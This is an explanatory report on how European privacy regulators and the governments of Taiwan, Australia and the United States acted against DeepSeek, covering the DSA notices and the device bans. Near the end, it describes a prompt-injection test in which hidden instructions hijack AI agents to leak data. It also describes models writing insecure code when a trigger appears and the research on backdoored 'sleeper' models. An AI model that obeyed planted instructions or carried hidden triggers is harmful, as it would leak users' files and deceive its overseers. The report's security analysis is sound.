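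This seems right about the data that DeepSeek collects and keeps on its own servers, but less convincing about the data it passes to processors. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR and a Chinese cloud company is a separate organisation outside the EU, so giving that company a German user's prompt looks like a transfer under the same guidance. BlnBDI based its finding on this step, writing in its annual report for 2025 that DeepSeek could not show adequate protection when it passed data to Chinese processors.

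Berlin's case lacks detail about that step. The PIPC had shown that DeepSeek sent Korean users' prompts to Volcano Engine, but DeepSeek stopped this less than a month before Berlin's request, and it isn't clear whether the change covered German users. Christakis's objection would have been much easier to answer if BlnBDI had named a processor and described what that processor received.

### Why Berlin's notice was not a ban

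Regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines, and heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that blocking an app would be a novelty. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no establishment in the EU, so on 27 June 2025 BlnBDI instead notified the Irish subsidiaries of Apple and Google that DeepSeek's app was "illegal content".

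BlnBDI submitted its notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 requires platforms to provide a way for anyone to report content they believe is illegal, such as a listing for a counterfeit handbag. The platform must examine the report but can decide to leave the content up. BlnBDI coordinated its notice with regulators in three other German states, which gave it political weight but didn't change its legal force. A separate body, the Federal Network Agency, enforces the DSA in Germany, and BlnBDI had informed it beforehand.

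A notice can still put pressure on a platform. The DSA generally protects platforms from liability for other people's illegal content that they don't know about, and a notice can end that protection. But under Article 16 this happens only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A counterfeit handbag might pass that test, but specialists dispute whether DeepSeek's data flows count as transfers under the GDPR, so Apple and Google had a respectable argument for not deciding the question themselves. The Cross-Border Data Forum, summarising an article by Christakis, stresses that a notice only informs the platform of an allegation and does not compel removal.

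BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records that Google and Apple both refused to block the app, but it doesn't give their reasons. Some accounts, such as Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, say that only Google refused and Apple stayed silent, which was true in August 2025.

BlnBDI said it would file a complaint under Article 20 of the DSA, which obliges platforms to reconsider such decisions. If the complaint failed, BlnBDI could take the dispute to an outside settlement body under Article 21, which cannot impose a binding solution. No result appears to be public as of December 2026.

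The EDPB has since told privacy regulators and DSA authorities to consult each other when a case under one law raises questions under the other, in the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026). That might help Berlin get support from the authorities that enforce the DSA, but it doesn't give a notice the force of an order.

### Why DeepSeek satisfied only one of them

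DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea within weeks, but it told Italy that European law didn't apply and refused Berlin's request. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to differences in leverage. South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, has a reputation for tough enforcement, including orders to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, while European regulators had little leverage over a company with no EU office and little need for European users.

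The regulators' leverage probably mattered, but so did what they demanded. The PIPC asked DeepSeek to stop one transfer, delete some data, translate a policy and add a setting, all of which it could do easily. It did not ask DeepSeek to move its servers, so the worker in Seoul still sends the contract to China. Berlin's regulator wanted DeepSeek either to stop sending data to China or to show that the data was protected there to a standard equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek could do the first only by building a separate service for Europe, and the second depends largely on Chinese law, which DeepSeek cannot change.

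DeepSeek did make concessions in Europe when they were similarly easy to make. In February 2025, it added a section for European users to its privacy policy. In May, after an interim ruling by the Greek regulator, it appointed a company in Vienna as its EU representative, and the regulator closed that part of its investigation the next day. These steps are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's original claim that the GDPR didn't apply.

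None of the three regulators announced that the Chinese state had obtained users' data. The Garante's order doesn't mention Chinese authorities. Kamp said that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data held by Chinese companies, but this is a claim about what the law allows, and she gave no example of them using those rights against a DeepSeek user. The PIPC found that prompts were sent to Volcano Engine, a private company, but its published findings don't describe any further transfer.

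## Why Taiwan, Australia and the United States barred DeepSeek from government systems

A government can bar software from its own computers if it decides the software might do harm, while a privacy regulator has to decide whether a company broke the law in handling people's data. In South Korea, government offices restricted DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). More than two months later, the country's privacy regulator published its finding that prompts had gone to Volcano Engine.

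### Acting on a possible harm

If an official in Canberra pastes a draft negotiating position into DeepSeek, the text goes to a server in China. Australia cannot get it back, and would probably never find out if a Chinese intelligence service read it. A government that waited for proof of such access might wait forever, even if the access were routine. A ban causes little inconvenience, because the official can use another chatbot.

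American judges accepted similar reasoning about Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017, and Congress then wrote the ban into law. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress was punishing it without a trial. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the ban was a precaution to protect government networks, not a punishment.

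The main objection is that this standard would apply to any Chinese online service, since the state can also demand data that a Chinese shopping site keeps in China. DeepSeek could fix every flaw in its app, stop sharing data with other companies, and still fail to meet the standard. American law has also long let intelligence agencies compel US companies to hand over foreigners' messages, so a French ministry could ban ChatGPT on similar grounds.

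The objection correctly describes how broadly the standard applies, but it doesn't give governments a good reason to use DeepSeek. Any government can sensibly refuse to put confidential documents on servers that a rival state can search, and the French ministry might be sensible to refuse too. The objection is stronger against people who cite the bans as proof that DeepSeek did something wrong, because a ban based on server location isn't evidence that DeepSeek treats data worse than other Chinese companies do.

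### Taiwan and Australia acted before the main studies

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced its restriction on DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, and Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed a formal ban on 3 February. The ban covers central and local government, public schools, state-owned companies, critical infrastructure and government-funded foundations. The ministry's main reasons were that DeepSeek is a Chinese product and that using it sends data across borders, with a risk of leaks. The cabinet also mentioned censorship in the chatbot's answers and possible copyright violations in its training.

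Taiwan already had rules from 2019 against government use of technology that endangers national cyber security. They let an agency with no alternative apply for approval to use a restricted product. The ban doesn't apply to private users.

Australia followed on 4 February. Stephanie Foster, the Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, directed government bodies to prevent anyone from using or installing DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" on government systems and devices, and to remove any copies they found. The department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) announced the mandatory direction the same day.

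The direction binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which include the Australian Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology, according to HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans*. It does not cover government-owned corporations such as Australia Post. Agencies can seek exemptions for national security and regulatory work, including law enforcement, if they take precautions. Private citizens can still use DeepSeek. The South Australian Government adopted a matching rule for its own agencies and likewise said that people could still use DeepSeek on personal devices.

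Foster based her decision on "threat and risks analysis", which the government did not publish. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that national security and intelligence agencies had advised her. She said she was concerned about DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial" directions from a foreign government, meaning demands that no court has reviewed. This is a legal argument about what China could do, and it is consistent with Chinese law on police demands for data.

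Neither Taiwan nor Australia cited a technical test in its public reasons. The best-known tests, Feroot's of the login page and NowSecure's of the iPhone app, were published after their announcements, on 5 and 6 February. But the security company Wiz had already reported on 29 January that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing chat histories in plain text. This serious finding was evidence of carelessness, not of a link to the Chinese state, but it was arguably a better reason to keep government documents away from DeepSeek than anything in the two official announcements.

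More than nine months after banning DeepSeek from government systems, Taiwan published its own inspection of five Chinese AI apps, in which DeepSeek had the fewest violations. The ban is based on where the product comes from, so this finding doesn't undermine it. But the finding suggests that so many governments named DeepSeek first more because of its fame than its conduct.

Australia also gave almost the same reasons for acting against Kaspersky, a Russian company. Foster issued that direction on 21 February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs. In October she issued a wider direction with a "Deny List" of products, according to Cyber Daily, this time citing "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage".

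The bans by Australia's national government, South Australia and Victoria reflect a single judgement about DeepSeek, so counting bans can mislead. Both states pointed to the national government's risk assessment when they restricted DeepSeek. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* defines the banned products more broadly, to include anything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", but it describes itself as a response to Foster's direction.

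American states acted at about the same time. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 11 February, and by then there were studies to cite. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists unencrypted data transmission, weak resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and a failure to block harmful requests. Only the first is about users' data, since a chatbot can answer a harmful request without leaking any.

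### The American order of 2026

The US federal government as a whole took longer to act. In December 2025 Congress barred DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for security work and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. DHS issued an order for civilian agencies dated 24 July 2026, but the public could not read it until it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October.

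DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of the Kaspersky ban, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. An interagency council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council can use secret as well as public evidence. A company can challenge an order in a federal appeals court, which can also review classified material, so the government needs some support for its decision but doesn't have to make all of it public.

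Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the DHS order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from existing systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds that it applies to contractors and subcontractors serving those agencies. It does not cover national security systems or stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

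An agency can ask for an exception within 60 days if it has a "compelling justification", such as work it could not otherwise do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. It is unclear when the 60 days began. If they began on 24 July, the deadline passed about four weeks before the order became public in October.

The US Department of Homeland Security describes DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company", so its case does not depend on state ownership. The department argues that federal employees' prompts could produce "actionable intelligence" because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' infrastructure. It also warns that DeepSeek may fingerprint users and that the iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities".

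Bot Mutiny names three of the sources in the order's footnotes, and each leads back to something already public by April 2025:

- DeepSeek's privacy policy is the company's own admission that it stores data in China.
- NowSecure's study is the source for the flaws in the iPhone app, and it covers fingerprinting too. It was nearly 18 months old when DHS signed the order.
- A report by a House of Representatives committee relies on Feroot for its claim about China Mobile.

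The footnotes thus add little to what security researchers had found in one week of February 2025. NowSecure, Feroot, the committee and DHS share some of the same evidence, so counting them as four separate sources counts some of it twice. DHS may also have secret evidence, and the order refers to "affiliated evidence" that the council reviewed, but outsiders can't assess it.

DeepSeek's privacy policy is enough to support DHS's central argument, so the technical studies are barely necessary. DHS was more cautious than it needed to be in writing that entering prompts "may" transfer sensitive data to China.

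### Does the argument cover DeepSeek's models on American servers?

The data argument doesn't work for open weights. If an American company sells the Treasury a document search tool that runs the weights on a server in Virginia, DeepSeek doesn't receive the prompts. DHS seems to recognise this, because it limits its warning about accounts and fingerprinting to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models, but the order still bans the search tool.

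DHS also argues that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." The malware claim is doubtful, because developers usually distribute weights in a file format that holds only numbers and can't run commands. DeepSeek also publishes small programs for running its models. These could in principle contain malware, but anyone can read the code before running it. There seems to be no public example of malware in DeepSeek's official releases.

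Other vulnerabilities are a more serious worry, because moving the weights to Virginia doesn't remove them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. The attacker hides an instruction, such as "send me the user's password", in something the agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. Any criminal who hijacked an agent this way could make it leak the Treasury's files, without the Chinese government's help.

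In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The share of answers with such flaws rose from the usual 19 per cent to about 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. But a developer could also produce this kind of behaviour deliberately. Researchers led by Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to write safe code unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, and that ordinary safety training may not remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek did this.

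These findings are a good reason to test a model before giving it access to government files. It is less clear that they justify a blanket ban, because CAISI and CrowdStrike tested models from 2025 and DeepSeek has since released newer ones. The best defence of the ban is that nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden triggers, so an agency cannot be sure that a model has none. But that argument would apply to any model from a developer the government distrusts, wherever its users' data goes.

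Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the ban on third-party products will also be hard to enforce. According to GovConExec, CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. A software supplier may have built one of them into a product without telling customers. It is also unclear whether "developed using" covers an American model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers but containing none of its weights.

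### The stronger American allegations

Some American politicians and officials have gone well beyond DHS's claim about what might happen. In February 2025, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who proposed a ban on DeepSeek on government devices, said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). The Feroot story, published the same week, showed a possible route for data to reach China Mobile but no theft.

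In a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*, released on 16 April 2025, the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of funnelling Americans' data to China through "backend infrastructure" connected to China Mobile. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together.

The committee published its sources. DeepSeek's privacy policy supports the first part of the accusation, that Americans' data goes to China. The second part rests on Feroot's work, and the headline finding omits the committee's caveat that the extent of any data transmission is unconfirmed. The word "connected" is also vague. It could mean that China Mobile receives a readable copy of someone's prompts, or only that the data crosses a state-owned network. State-owned operators run China's international internet links, so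 data going to almost any Chinese website passes through their networks, usually encrypted.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking on condition of anonymity, told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official was alleging that the Chinese state had actually obtained data, not just that it could.

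The official published no evidence for the claim about user data, cited no document or example of a user, and did not explain what "user information" meant. It could mean prompts or just account names, and "statistics" might mean only the total number of users. The official gave more detail on the military claim, telling Reuters that procurement records for the Chinese military and related bodies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify those records, which have no bearing on users' data.

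A senior official may well have seen intelligence that the public can't, so the allegation deserves some weight. But because the official is anonymous, nobody has to answer for it if it is wrong. The reasons DHS gave thirteen months later, after a review that could draw on secret evidence, concerned what Chinese authorities could do with the data. Bot Mutiny's account of the order includes no claim that they had already received any. DHS might have left out such a claim to protect its sources, so its absence is only weak evidence against the official's allegation.

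### How the Chinese government replied

In February 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun denied that China makes companies collect data illegally. In response to the bans, he objected to governments stretching the idea of national security and turning trade and technology into political issues.

In October 2026, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated only the second part when asked about the American order. She said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights, according to *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The report contains no reply to DHS's points about servers and legal access.

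China's commerce ministry was angrier. It called the order "discriminatory" and accused Washington of ignoring understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). It threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm, as Zhang (2026) also reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*.

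The charge of discrimination is partly right. DHS's argument about servers and legal access depends on DeepSeek being in China, and an American company with the same flaws in its app would probably have been asked to fix them. But the United States has not reserved this treatment for Chinese companies. It banned Kaspersky, a Russian company, and issued the first order under the 2018 act against Acronis, a Swiss-based software company.

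DeepSeek has said very little. It did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the US order, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).
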